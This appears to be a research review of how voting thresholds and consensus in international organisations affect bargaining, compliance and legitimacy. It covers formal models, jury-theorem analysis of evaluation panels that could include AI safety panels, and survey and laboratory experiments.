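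The reasoning about vetoes also has a gap, because a state's position can change. A state may sincerely accept an inspection schedule, then five years later elect a government that does not want the inspectors. Under unanimity, any other member can veto a change to the schedule and keep the new government bound by a decision it would have blocked.

### Bargaining in the shadow of a vote

Members of an international organisation may seek consensus even when a majority could win a vote. Lockwood Payton looked at 102 organisations whose charters contained a voting rule other than unanimity. Eighteen of them, including the WTO and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), also had a written consensus procedure, and under all but one of these, members were meant to try consensus first. In other bodies, such as the General Assembly, the practice developed even though the charter did not call for it.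 Lockwood Payton argues that governments in such bodies bargain in "the shadow of the vote". They estimate how a vote would end, then either settle for something close to that result or offer other members something to avoid it.

Typically, the chair consults the main groups of governments, revises the text and then asks the meeting whether anyone objects. At the WTO, only members present at the meeting can block consensus by objecting. On the IMF's executive board, the chair looks for "the sense of the meeting", which the IMF defines as a position backed by directors with enough votes to carry it if a vote were held.

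A government that dislikes a text has to consider whether the body might vote on it. A lone objection blocks the proposal in a body that never votes, but where a vote is possible, it can end the consensus without necessarily stopping the decision. Zamora calls consensus a kind of informal unanimity and observes that a single dissenter can force a showdown vote.

A hypothetical 60-member body decides by two-thirds of yes and no votes if consensus fails. The sponsors of an inspection measure expect 38 votes in favour, 12 against and 10 abstentions, so they would win with 76% of the votes cast. The opponents can calculate this too. They need 20 votes to block the measure, so they must persuade eight of the ten abstainers to vote no. If they cannot, they will probably accept a small change in the wording in return for not objecting to consensus. If they already had 20 votes, the sponsors would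 have to make a substantial concession or drop the proposal.

Both sides have reasons to avoid a vote. The sponsors may have misjudged their support, and a vote puts the division on record. They may also later need the cooperation of the states they outvoted. Zamora quotes a 1954 article by McIntyre, who thought that outvoting members was of little use in agencies that depend on governments to carry out their decisions. Sponsors who hold out for consensus seem to share the belief that outvoted states comply less, but their behaviour is not evidence that the belief is correct.

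Objectors who lose a vote reveal how isolated they are and forfeit whatever the sponsors were offering. Lockwood Payton thinks such offers often include side-payments, such as aid, loans or support on another issue. She concedes that these are hard to observe, because governments rarely admit to selling their positions and consensus leaves no record of how each would have voted. She suggests that consensus between blocs with opposed interests is a credible sign of a trade, but it could equally mean that one bloc agreed because it expected to lose a vote.

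Some governments want it on record that they do not support a decision, even if they do not want to stop it. In 1992 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the IAEA's annual report by 146 votes to none, with Cuba, Iraq, Jordan, Sudan and Yemen abstaining. If those five had kept quiet, the resolution could have been adopted by consensus, and outsiders could not have told them apart from its supporters.

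States that join a consensus only because they expect to lose a vote complicate any comparison between voted and consensus decisions. If the 12 opponents in the invented body give way for this reason, they are in effect outvoted. If they then delay compliance, the records will show poor compliance with a consensus decision. The selection problem probably makes voting look worse than it is. States that give way in this manner do the same to consensus, and nobody knows how many there are.

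### When nobody expects a vote

The possibility of a vote stops influencing negotiations if members no longer believe that one could really take place. The WTO's founding agreement requires members to vote if they cannot reach consensus, in most cases by simple majority. In 1995, members agreed on the terms of Ecuador's admission and of some temporary exemptions from trade rules, then held postal ballots to approve them. Few ballots came back, and some arrived late. The members then decided to handle such matters by consensus too, although any of them may still ask for a vote.

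In December 2002 the United States alone held up an exemption meant to help poor countries import cheap copies of patented medicines. The other WTO members could have granted it by a three-quarters majority, but nobody asked for a vote, and the talks went on until August 2003. The United States had a veto in effect because the others were unwilling to outvote it. An objector on the IMF's board has far less bargaining power, because the chair counts the voting weight behind each position.

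### Whom consensus protects

A small country might not have been able to hold out for eight months. Steinberg (2002) builds a general argument on this difference in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, a study of how governments opened and closed the big rounds of trade negotiations at the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). When governments bargain within the rules, each can refuse a bad deal, so nobody ends up worse off and the gains are roughly balanced. When strong states use leverage from outside the rules, such as access to their markets, they are "invisibly weighting the process", and the outcome is lopsided and may leave some members worse off. In Steinberg's account, governments opened trade rounds by bargaining within the rules, but closed them through this outside leverage.

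The clearest case is the end of the Uruguay Round in 1994. Some GATT members were reluctant to accept the new commitments and could have refused them under the old agreement, so the major traders planned to leave GATT and join the new treaty that created the WTO. According to a description quoted by Forethought, any member that wanted to keep its trading rights with them had to join too, whether or not it liked the terms. A veto over changes to the old agreement gave members little protection once the largest markets had left it.

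According to Gould's summary of Steinberg, strong states kept a rule that formally treats everyone as equal because consensus talks show them what weaker members will tolerate, and because the result looks legitimate, which makes members more likely to implement it. If this is right, members can accept a decision because it was reached by consensus, even though pressure determined its content. But Steinberg's evidence concerns how governments reached their bargains and who gained from them. It does not establish that members complied with them better than they would have with decisions made by vote.

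The usual reply is that consensus gives weak states leverage they would otherwise lack. Before the Uruguay Round, a group of developing countries and middle powers blocked agreement on opening the talks. According to Lockwood Payton, who takes the episode from Steinberg, the United States, the European Community and Japan then added issues the group wanted. Gould thinks even the trade cases only partly support Steinberg, because the earlier Tokyo Round ended in a bargain closer to what developing countries had asked for.

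Lockwood Payton's own argument, that consensus appeals to whoever expects to lose a vote, is more convincing than either general claim. When she wrote, industrialised countries made up about 15% of the IMF's members but held 64% of the votes, so developing countries had reason to want consensus. In bodies with one vote per state, powerful countries risked being outvoted, and they asked for consensus.

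The negotiations on the law of the sea in the 1970s followed the second pattern. Developing countries had well over two-thirds of the delegations and wanted to decide by simple majority. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community refused to negotiate on those terms. Since a treaty on the oceans was worth little without them, the majority accepted consensus as its second choice. In 1982 the United States demanded a vote anyway, and the conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States has never ratified it. Being outvoted was probably not the reason, since the United States had objected to the rules on seabed mining well before the vote and would hardly have ratified the same text if it had been adopted by consensus.

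It is unclear from the statistics who drove the spread of consensus. In Lockwood Payton's data, 78% of the organisations with both a consensus procedure and a voting rule had a major power among their founders, against 59% of those with only a voting rule. The first group has only 18 cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Gould found no significant link between consensus and American membership, but consensus was more likely when the founding members were more democratic. With other factors at their average, a rise in her democracy score from near the middle of its range to near the top increased the predicted probability of consensus from 39% to 62%.

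She attributes this to secrecy, because without a recorded vote an elected government can agree to something abroad and complain about it at home. She does not observe this motive directly, and democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways. If she is right, however, consensus would make it easier for the democratic allies of a state suspected of cheating to accept a finding against it, because none of them would have to defend a yes vote.

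### The Montreal Protocol's unused vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has an unusually strong voting rule for a technical treaty. Under Article 2, paragraph 9, the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls. They must first make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the change, called an adjustment, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting. An adjustment binds every party, normally six months after notification, and no party can opt out.

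If 150 developing and 50 developed countries vote, an adjustment needs 134 votes, including at least 26 from developed countries. Twenty-five developed countries can therefore block it, while developing countries on their own need 67 no votes. The separate majority required among developing countries adds nothing in this case, because 67 no votes already prevent a two-thirds majority. The double majority mostly protects the smaller, richer group. It was still a concession by that group, since the original 1987 text required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals.

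The parties to the Montreal Protocol have adjusted its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals repeatedly since 1990, and no adjustment is publicly known to have gone to a vote. In 2007, they agreed by consensus to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the transitional substitutes for the most damaging chemicals, and promised funding for developing countries. Reluctant governments had reason to negotiate because they could not count on a veto, but also because of the funding, so it is hard to say how much the possibility of a vote contributed.

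The voting rule applies only to chemicals already covered by the treaty. Adding one takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, so outvoting opponents would not bind them. In 2009, several governments proposed adding hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. India and some Gulf states resisted formal negotiations for years. The parties reached consensus in Kigali in 2016, seven years after the proposal. To get it, they set a freeze in 2024 for most developing countries but gave the most reluctant governments, India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states, until 2028.

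Compliance with the Protocol has been very good, and the parties have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. This record cannot show that consensus works better than voting, because the parties have not voted on adjustments, so there are no outvoted states to compare with the rest. A fund that has paid developing countries' conversion costs since the early 1990s, limits on trade with non-members and affordable substitutes would have helped under any voting rule. Consensus among governments also did not ensure that every factory complied. After 2012, emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 rose again, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China.

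The closest any party to the Montreal Protocol has come to being outvoted was in 1995, when Russia warned that it would miss the deadline for ending production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals the treaty set out to ban. The other parties attached conditions to Russia's exports and to foreign assistance. By most accounts, Russia objected and the meeting adopted the decision anyway, without a vote. Russia closed its CFC plants at the end of 2000, several years late and with money from foreign donors. That money probably mattered more than how the meeting made its decision.

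## What formal models predict

Economists have built formal models of voting rules, which describe mathematically what members would do if they pursued their aims consistently. A model can show what would have to be true for outvoted states to comply less, but not that they actually do. Surprisingly, in the best-known model of voting among sovereign states, a stricter threshold can make a state that loses a vote more likely to defy the decision.

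### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the basic trade-off in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule for a group before knowing what the group would vote on. In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", they asked how two kinds of cost change as more members have to agree.

External costs are the harm that a member expects from decisions he opposes. They fall as the threshold rises, and according to the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they disappear only if every member has to consent. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise slowly at low thresholds, because if one member demands too much, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity nobody is replaceable, so each member can hold out for the whole gain from the agreement. Buchanan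 and Tullock also count bargains that never happen as a decision cost, and they think the total might approach infinity in a large group. They concede in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the best rule if only decision costs mattered.

The best rule for this person minimizes the sum of the two costs. The figures below are for an invented inspection body with 40 members. The "exposed" state has many sensitive factories, and losing a vote harms it three times as much as it harms the "sheltered" state.

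| Votes needed | Cost of being outvoted (exposed state) | Cost of deciding | Total for exposed state | Total for sheltered state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (simple majority) | 30 | 4 | 34 | 14 |
| 27 (two-thirds) | 18 | 9 | 27 | 15 |
| 30 (three-quarters) | 12 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| 36 (nine-tenths) | 3 | 40 | 43 | 41 |
| 40 (unanimity) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The exposed state wants a three-quarters rule and the sheltered state a simple majority. Both have done their sums correctly.

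The costs may not point to a single intermediate threshold. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) notes that the best choice may be unanimity or leaving the matter to private decisions, and that several majorities can be equally good. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want different rules for different decisions. They thought a person might insist on near unanimity, or prefer no collective decision, where a vote could take away established property rights. Governments often have the same preferences about their military sites.

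A government that fears its neighbour's weapons programme is harmed if an inspection body fails to inspect, and a unanimity rule does not protect it from that harm. In Buchanan and Tullock's scheme, the harm counts as a decision cost, along with the losses from other agreements that are never reached. If the harm is large, the decision-cost curve rises well before the voting threshold reaches unanimity, and the best threshold is lower.

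### Why no rule satisfies everyone

Posner and Sykes apply the same reasoning to states. *Lit review of some international organisations* (rosehadshar, 2026), the forum version of Forethought's note, lists the four factors they consider. Two are Buchanan and Tullock's costs, with external costs renamed exploitation costs. The other two are how much members differ in what they gain or lose, and how much they care about the future. Posner and Sykes use these factors to predict lower voting thresholds in groups of similar states and in groups of rich ones.

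If members differ widely, any threshold will be wrong for some of them, because counting votes does not measure how much each member cares. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, make the same criticism of ordinary democracies. Majority rule gives everyone an equal chance to influence the result, but no extra weight to people with more at stake. For example, ten states might each gain 1 from a new reporting rule while three states each lose 5. The rule passes by 10 votes to 3, although the total loss of 15 exceeds the total gain of 10. A three-quarters threshold would not stop it either, since 10 of 13 is 77%.

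Posner and Sykes discuss quadratic voting as a remedy. Members buy votes, and the price is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and five cost 25. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, members should buy votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. The three losers in the example would then outvote the ten winners by about 15 to 10.

Posner and Sykes admit that the idea may be too unusual for any organisation to adopt soon, but they think it exposes the flaws in existing rules. The idea suits votes on trade or standards better than votes on inspections. A state hiding a chemical weapons plant has a very strong interest in keeping inspectors out, and few people would want a voting system to give that interest its full weight.

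### When nobody can enforce the vote

Buchanan and Tullock assumed that the losers of a vote comply with the decision. A town can collect a tax from residents who voted against it, but the IAEA cannot force a government to admit inspectors. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) asked which voting rules would work if each member could refuse to comply. The *American Economic Review* published a later version in 2006.

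In Maggi and Morelli's model, members face an endless series of yes-or-no proposals, each of which works only if every member takes part. They give the example of a common tariff, which fails if goods can still enter the economic union through one member that keeps the old rate. Success brings all members the same benefit, but the burden of taking part varies. Members whose burden is smaller than the benefit are in favour, and the rest are against. Each government knows only its own burden. Members are alike before a proposal arises, and none can predict whether it will favour the next one.

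In a hypothetical organisation with 30 members, a successful proposal brings each member a benefit of 10. Taking part places a burden of 4 on each supporter and 20 on each opponent, so a supporter gains 6 and an opponent loses 10. With 19 supporters, the total gain of 114 exceeds the total loss of 110, but with 18, the gain is only 108 and the loss is 120. With an outside enforcer, the organisation would therefore do best with a threshold of 19 votes.

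Without an enforcer, each of the 11 losers can save 10 by refusing. Maggi and Morelli assume that any refusal ends cooperation for good, so the loser has to compare this saving with everything it would gain from cooperation in the future. In simplified form, an outvoted state complies if

c ≤ δV / (1 − δ)

Here c is the cost of complying now, and V is the value of continued cooperation per period. The weight the government gives to the next period relative to the present one is δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is the sum of all future benefits, δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on.

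With c = 10 and V = 2, a government with δ = 0.9 complies because future cooperation is worth 18 to it. At δ = 0.8, it is worth only 8, so the government defects. The threshold is about 0.83. V would be roughly 2 in the 30-member organisation if each government independently favoured three proposals in four.

This condition is a simplification, because a government has only a vague idea of V, the burden of complying changes from one decision to the next, and a single refusal seldom ends all cooperation. It is still useful for identifying what would have to change for an outvoted state to comply. The decision must be less burdensome, the organisation must be worth more to the state, or the state must care more about the future.

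In Maggi and Morelli's interpretation, δ is lower if a government is impatient, if it may soon fall from power, or if the organisation seldom makes decisions. For a government that discounts benefits by 5% a year, δ is 0.95 if the body decides something every year, and future cooperation is worth 38. If the body decides something every five years, δ is about 0.77 and future cooperation is worth less than 7, so the government defects. This suggests that governments are less likely to comply with rare and burdensome demands, such as challenge inspections, unless a refusal also puts the body's routine work at risk.

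### Why a slightly higher threshold does not help

Maggi and Morelli found that the best workable rule depends on whether δ is above a critical level. If it is, members can use the threshold they would choose with an enforcer, which is 19 in the example. Otherwise, their best workable rule is unanimity. A threshold between these two is never the best choice.

For example, if the organisation raises its threshold from 19 votes to 25, at most five members can lose a vote, instead of 11, but each of them still saves 10 by refusing to comply. The organisation also passes only about 20% of proposals, down from 95%, and V falls from 2 to about 0.75. At δ = 0.9, future cooperation is then worth less than 7, so a state that would have complied under the lower threshold now defects to save 10.

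Unanimity avoids the problem because it leaves no outvoted states, but it can still be a poor rule because large groups rarely agree. If each government independently has a 75% chance of favouring a proposal, 30 governments will all favour fewer than one proposal in 5,000, while five will all favour almost one in four. Maggi and Morelli therefore expect organisations that use unanimity to be smaller, and Blake and Lockwood Payton found unanimity more often in smaller organisations.

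The model counts against raising a threshold above the level members would choose if they had an enforcer, when the only aim is to make the losers more willing to comply. That level may itself be two-thirds or three-quarters, depending on how much opponents lose compared with what supporters gain, so the model does not count against two-thirds rules in general.

Maggi and Morelli find that majority voting is easier to sustain among governments with similar preferences, because these governments gain more from the organisation and have more to lose by defying it. This may seem surprising, since like-minded governments can also reach unanimity more easily.

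In the same model, the best arrangement for a middle range of δ is unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority voting for technical ones. If future cooperation is worth 18 to a government, it would accept being outvoted when its loss is 10 but not when its loss is 25. The European Union roughly follows this pattern, with unanimity on foreign policy and majorities on most other matters. The IAEA Board does not, since it has a stricter voting rule for the budget than for safeguards breaches.

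Payments to the losers widen the range of conditions in which majority voting works. At δ = 0.8, each outvoted state in the example would need 2 more to comply, and the 19 winners could cover that for all 11 losers by paying about 1.2 each. But the winners may refuse to pay, and supporters may vote no in the hope of being paid. If governments care little enough about the future, unanimity remains the best rule even with payments.

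In Maggi and Morelli's model, organisations that can admit new members may switch from unanimity to majority voting but never the reverse. Maggi and Morelli cite the European Union and the International Organization for Standardization as examples, and say that examples of the reverse are hard to think of. The WTO did make the reverse switch in practice, though not in its formal rules, when it moved from ballots to consensus in 1995.

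### How far the model fits inspections

The assumption that members cannot tell which side they will be on is plausible for shipping standards or test methods, where a government that loses this year may well win next year. It is much less plausible for a state under investigation, such as Iran, which has little reason to expect the next IAEA vote on its nuclear sites to go in its favor. For such a state, V may be close to zero or even negative, in which case it will not comply, however patient it is.

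Maggi and Morelli acknowledge this limit. They suspect, but have not worked out formally, that states with less to lose from a breakdown are harder to punish, and that in that case the best workable rule may give a veto to those states alone. The Security Council has a similar rule, which gives a veto only to its permanent members.

The threat to end all cooperation after one refusal is also hard to believe, because the loyal members would suffer too and would be tempted to forgive. Maggi and Morelli suggest expulsion as a more credible penalty, but the OPCW has no power to expel members, and expulsion would end the inspections that the others most want to continue.

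In the basic model, the project fails if any member stays out. In an extension, the project can work without everyone, but members who stay out receive little or none of the benefit. Inspections are different because a state that bars inspectors from its own plants is still safer if they visit everyone else's. It can therefore defect without losing all of V, which makes compliance harder to secure than the simple condition implies.

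In the model, organisations use unanimity if outvoted members would defect, so members comply under both majority and unanimity rules. If governments chose their voting rules this carefully, researchers comparing majority and unanimity bodies would find no difference in compliance, even though a badly chosen majority rule would lead to defections.

### Voting on facts

A panel deciding whether a ship, a chemical plant or an AI model is unsafe has to find a correct answer, whereas a council deciding whether to punish a state has to settle a conflict of interests. The classic result for such panels is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, but if each is more likely to be wrong, it becomes less reliable.

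Suppose nine independent evaluators, each right 80% of the time, judge whether a system is unsafe. The body declares it unsafe if enough of them say so.

| Votes needed to declare a system unsafe | Unsafe systems caught | Safe systems wrongly declared unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 (majority) | 98% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 91% | 0.3% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 0.03% |
| 9 of 9 (unanimity) | 13% | about 1 in 2 million |

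If nine evaluators judge independently and each recognizes a real danger 80% of the time, a majority of them will recognize it about 98% of the time. A rule that requires unanimity to declare a danger would miss most dangers, because all nine evaluators would recognize the same one only about 13% of the time.

Among 1,000 systems of which 50 are unsafe, a five-vote majority rule misses one unsafe system and raises 19 false alarms, while a six-vote rule misses four and raises three false alarms. The five-vote rule is therefore better if missing an unsafe system is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, and the six-vote rule is better otherwise. A unanimity rule misses 43 of the 50, so it would make sense only if false alarms were disastrous.

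The effect of a unanimity rule also depends on whether the panel must agree that a system is safe or that it is unsafe. If all nine evaluators had to agree that a system is safe before anyone could use it, almost no unsafe system would get through, but 87% of the safe ones would fail too. Requiring all nine to agree that a system is unsafe would protect the manufacturer instead of the public, because any one evaluator could block that finding.

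### Shared errors

These figures depend on the evaluators making their mistakes independently, which often isn't the case. Evaluators may use the same instrument, rely on the same company's data or have trained in the same laboratory. If a common flaw leads all nine to pass an unsafe system one time in ten, the majority rule catches 88% of unsafe systems instead of 98%. Adding 90 more evaluators with the same flaw could not raise this above 90%.

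Shared errors weaken the case for unanimity even more, because its main advantage is that it almost never produces false alarms. If a common flaw makes all nine judge a safe system unsafe one time in a hundred, the false alarm rate under unanimity rises from one in two million to one in a hundred, while the rule still catches only 13% of unsafe systems.

Complete agreement can therefore be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts in which an outsider may have captured the judges, for instance by bribing them. If all the judges agree, an honest panel is hard to tell from a captured one, whereas a dissenting vote suggests that at least some judges are free to speak. The best rule may then be to acquit a defendant whom every judge votes to convict, and the paper cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as an example. Few technical bodies would adopt such a rule, but nine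 independent evaluators who are each right 80% of the time should be unanimous in only about 13% of cases. If such a panel always agrees, its members are either much more accurate than that or not independent.

### Strategic votes

Evaluators who all want the right answer may also have a reason to vote against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed how a unanimity rule encourages this. When conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. If they do, they probably have a lot of evidence of guilt that she has not seen. A juror who privately leans towards innocence may therefore decide that her impression is wrong in the one situation where her vote matters, and vote guilty.

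The same applies to the nine evaluators. If an "unsafe" verdict must be unanimous, an evaluator whose test result is "safe" can change the verdict only when the other eight vote "unsafe". If those eight reported their results honestly, their evidence far outweighs hers, so she has reason to vote "unsafe" too. But if every evaluator reasons this way, an "unsafe" vote is no longer strong evidence of an "unsafe" test result.

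If safe and unsafe systems are equally common and evaluators regard both kinds of error as equally bad, then in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model an evaluator with a "safe" result would vote "unsafe" about three times in four under unanimity. The panel would catch 63% of unsafe systems, up from 13% under honest voting, but would also condemn 13% of safe ones. In this example, majority voting gives nobody a reason to vote strategically, so the panel would still catch 98% of unsafe systems and condemn 2% of safe ones. Unanimity therefore does worse than majority voting on both measures, even though it is supposed to prevent false alarms. Results under the six-vote rule change only slightly, to 94% and 1.5%.

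Adding evaluators makes false alarms more common under unanimity. In this example, the false alarm rate rises from 8% with three evaluators to 13% with nine, and approaches 16% in very large panels.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) objected that the model omits two features of real trials: jurors talk before they vote, and a divided jury can lead to a new trial instead of an acquittal. Both reduce the incentive to vote strategically. Technical panels more closely resemble Coughlan's version, since evaluators can compare test results and repeat a test when they disagree. However, discussion does not fully solve the problem. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen says that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

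*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory in the laboratory with groups of three or six, varying the voting rule and whether members could talk before voting. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well, but the groups' decisions departed from its predictions. Evaluators in an inspection body may stick to their own findings more than these volunteers did, because they have to sign their reports and defend them.

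A possible compromise is to let members vote no without vetoing. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, argue that majority rule combined with a right of veto is better than unanimity. Under unanimity, a no vote can mean either "my evidence points the other way" or "I cannot accept this whatever the evidence". If members can express these separately, the majority can weigh the evidence while each member can still block a decision it finds unacceptable. Consensus works a little like this when a government criticises a text but does not formally object. In an inspection body, though, a government could still use its veto to suppress evidence it knows is right.

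### What the models leave out

Jury models predict how likely a panel is to reach the correct verdict, but not whether anyone will accept it. A government may reject the finding of a panel that is right 98% of the time because none of its own scientists took part, yet it may accept the finding of a much less reliable panel that it helped choose.

Maggi and Morelli's model leaves out beliefs about fairness, which are central to legitimacy. In the model, a government that loses by one vote makes the same calculation about whether to comply as one that loses by twenty, provided that compliance is equally burdensome for both. It also makes no difference whether the majority listened to the losers or ignored them.

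A model could include perceived fairness by adding a term F to the value of future cooperation, representing the importance a government attaches to obeying a decision it considers fair. The outvoted state with δ = 0.8, which values the future at 8 and would lose 10 by complying, would then comply if F were at least 2. F could also be negative. A government that believes the body is biased may refuse even a demand that is easy to meet, because compliance would look like an admission that the body has authority over it.

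With this addition, a higher threshold could still improve compliance, but only if it made decisions seem much fairer to the losers. In the 30-member organisation, raising the threshold from 19 to 25 reduces the value of the future at δ = 0.8 from 8 to 3, because the organisation decides far less. F would then have to be 7 for the state to comply, instead of 2.

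## Experiments on accepting a lost vote

Researchers have randomly assigned voting rules to citizens in surveys and students in laboratories to test whether the rules affect how fair a decision seems and whether people obey it. These participants have far less at stake than a government does.

People might obey a rule more readily because they had a vote on it, or because it needed many votes to pass. They might obey it less readily because they voted against it and lost. Most experiments study the effect of having a vote. Very few vary the voting threshold, and the evidence on losing comes from small subgroups.

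### Asking citizens about the voting rule

*Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority…* (Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi, 2017) reports the survey that comes closest to testing a threshold. In February 2016, the researchers asked 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States about a "Global Climate Conference" of 190 countries, a lightly fictionalised version of the UN climate talks. About half the participants read that an agreement would pass if more than half of the countries voted for it, even if their own country voted against. The rest read that a single vote against would stop it. The researchers call this second rule consensus, but it is unanimity, because every country had to vote yes. They also varied whether an agreement would apply automatically or only after the national legislature had approved it.

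Participants then said whether they agreed that the conference played an important role in society and that it should continue to make decisions. The voting rule made no significant difference to either answer in either country.

The two groups whose legislature had to approve an agreement differed only in the voting rule, so comparing them best isolates its effect. In the American sample, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of unanimity on the share who fully agreed that the conference should continue was −11 to +3 percentage points. In the German sample, it was −2 to +9 points. Giving people's own country a veto is therefore unlikely to increase legitimacy by much, though it could increase it by several points among Germans.

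Participants may also not have understood what the rule meant. About 9% misidentified it twice, even though they had just read its description. When asked how much control the arrangement left to their country, Americans saw more control under unanimity, but Germans' answers did not differ significantly between a rule that gave Germany a veto and one that did not. People who do not connect a veto with control are unlikely to think better of a body for offering one.

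Americans who were extremely interested in international politics did react to the rules. They were more likely to want the conference to continue if it used majority voting and its agreements applied automatically than if countries had a veto and Congress had the last word, which is the opposite of what critics of majority voting would expect. This result is fragile because the interval runs from 13 to 70 points and the voting rule alone had no significant effect on this group.

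Anderson and colleagues also asked people why they considered the conference democratic or undemocratic. Of those who considered it undemocratic, 41% blamed the participation of undemocratic countries, 39% the influence of business, and 26% the voting rule. Of those who considered it democratic, 65% cited the voting rule. Each group included people who had read about different voting rules, so the answers do not show which rule reassured them.

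Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested a wider range of features in a late 2016 survey of about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most participants read one favourable sentence about the UN or the IMF, for instance that the IMF responds on time to financial crises. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

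| What the sentence described | Average gain in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.46 |
| Transparent decision-making | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decision-making | 0.26 |

Equal say is the feature closest to a voting rule, and it had the smallest effect. The effect was significant only when the researchers pooled the answers on security, climate and the economy. Efficient decision-making had a larger effect, which counts somewhat against the idea that a high threshold makes a body more legitimate, since a high threshold tends to slow decisions. But the comparison is loose, because states with one vote each have an equal say under both simple majority and unanimity. All six sentences also praised the organisation, so some of the gain may come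 from hearing anything good about it.

None of the six had a significant effect on confidence in the UN's work on climate change, not even the sentence about solving the problem. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the publicity around the Paris Agreement had already settled people's opinions. If they are right, hardly any procedure could have changed people's minds on the subject of the German and American survey, which took place two months after governments adopted the agreement. Fewer people have firm opinions about inspections of chemical plants, so the voting rule might matter more there.

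No participant in either survey was told that their country had lost a vote. The majority version of the climate survey raised the possibility, but people who are relaxed about a rule in the abstract may be angry when it produces a decision they dislike.

### Obeying a rule that the group chose

Laboratory experiments can measure behaviour as well as opinions. Many use a public goods game, in which each participant decides how much money to pay into a common fund. Everyone benefits from the fund, but each participant earns most by contributing nothing and benefiting from what the others pay in.

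Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, added penalties for free riding to such a game. Severe penalties stopped free riding almost completely. Mild penalties were too small to deter a selfish player. They did not achieve compliance when the experimenters imposed them, but worked much better when participants had voted for them. The vote led people to expect others to cooperate, and people tended to comply if they expected many others to do so. Oversight bodies mostly have only mild penalties, so the results for mild penalties are more relevant to them.

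Kroll, Cherry and Shogren (2007) found in *Voting, Punishment, and Public Goods* that voting alone did not raise contributions. Contributions rose when participants could also punish those who ignored the result.

Groups may also choose better rules than an outsider would impose. In *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, Ertan, Page and Putterman let participants vote on whom they could punish. No group ever allowed punishment of the highest contributors, which had been common in earlier experiments without such votes. Most groups eventually allowed punishment of low contributors. Such groups may cooperate better because of what the rule says, rather than because people obey the same rule more willingly when they have voted on it.

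Selection is another difficulty, because groups that vote for a penalty contain more people who would have cooperated anyway. *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change* distinguishes this selection effect from the signal a vote gives about other people's intentions, and from a remaining "democracy premium", the direct effect of having decided democratically.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to remove the selection effect. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. Two cooperators earned 50 points each and two defectors 40. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the other with 10. After ten rounds, each group voted by simple majority on whether to impose a 12-point fine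 on anyone who defected against a cooperator. A computer then decided at random whether the group's votes would count. If the votes did not count, the computer chose at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had counted.

The fine cut the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 60 points to 48, slightly less than the 50 for cooperating. But cooperating with a defector still earned only 10 points, while defecting against one earned 40. Someone who cared only about money should therefore cooperate only if they thought the other player was at least 94% likely to do the same, so the fine could work only if people trusted one another to respond to it.

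In the first round after the vote, 72% of students cooperated if their group had voted for the fine, and 50% if the computer had imposed it. Part of this gap arose because groups that voted for the fine contained more of its supporters, who were more likely to cooperate. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019, *The Democracy Effect*) reanalysed a larger set of data from the experiment and found that supporters made up 75% of the groups that adopted the fine by vote, but only 53% of all participants. In those groups, 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents cooperated. Weighting the two by their share of all participants gives a cooperation rate of 61% under a voted fine, compared with 48% under an imposed one. The raw gap in these data was 22 points, so selection accounted for about 9 points and the vote for 13. The evidence for the effect of the vote is moderate (p = 0.04).

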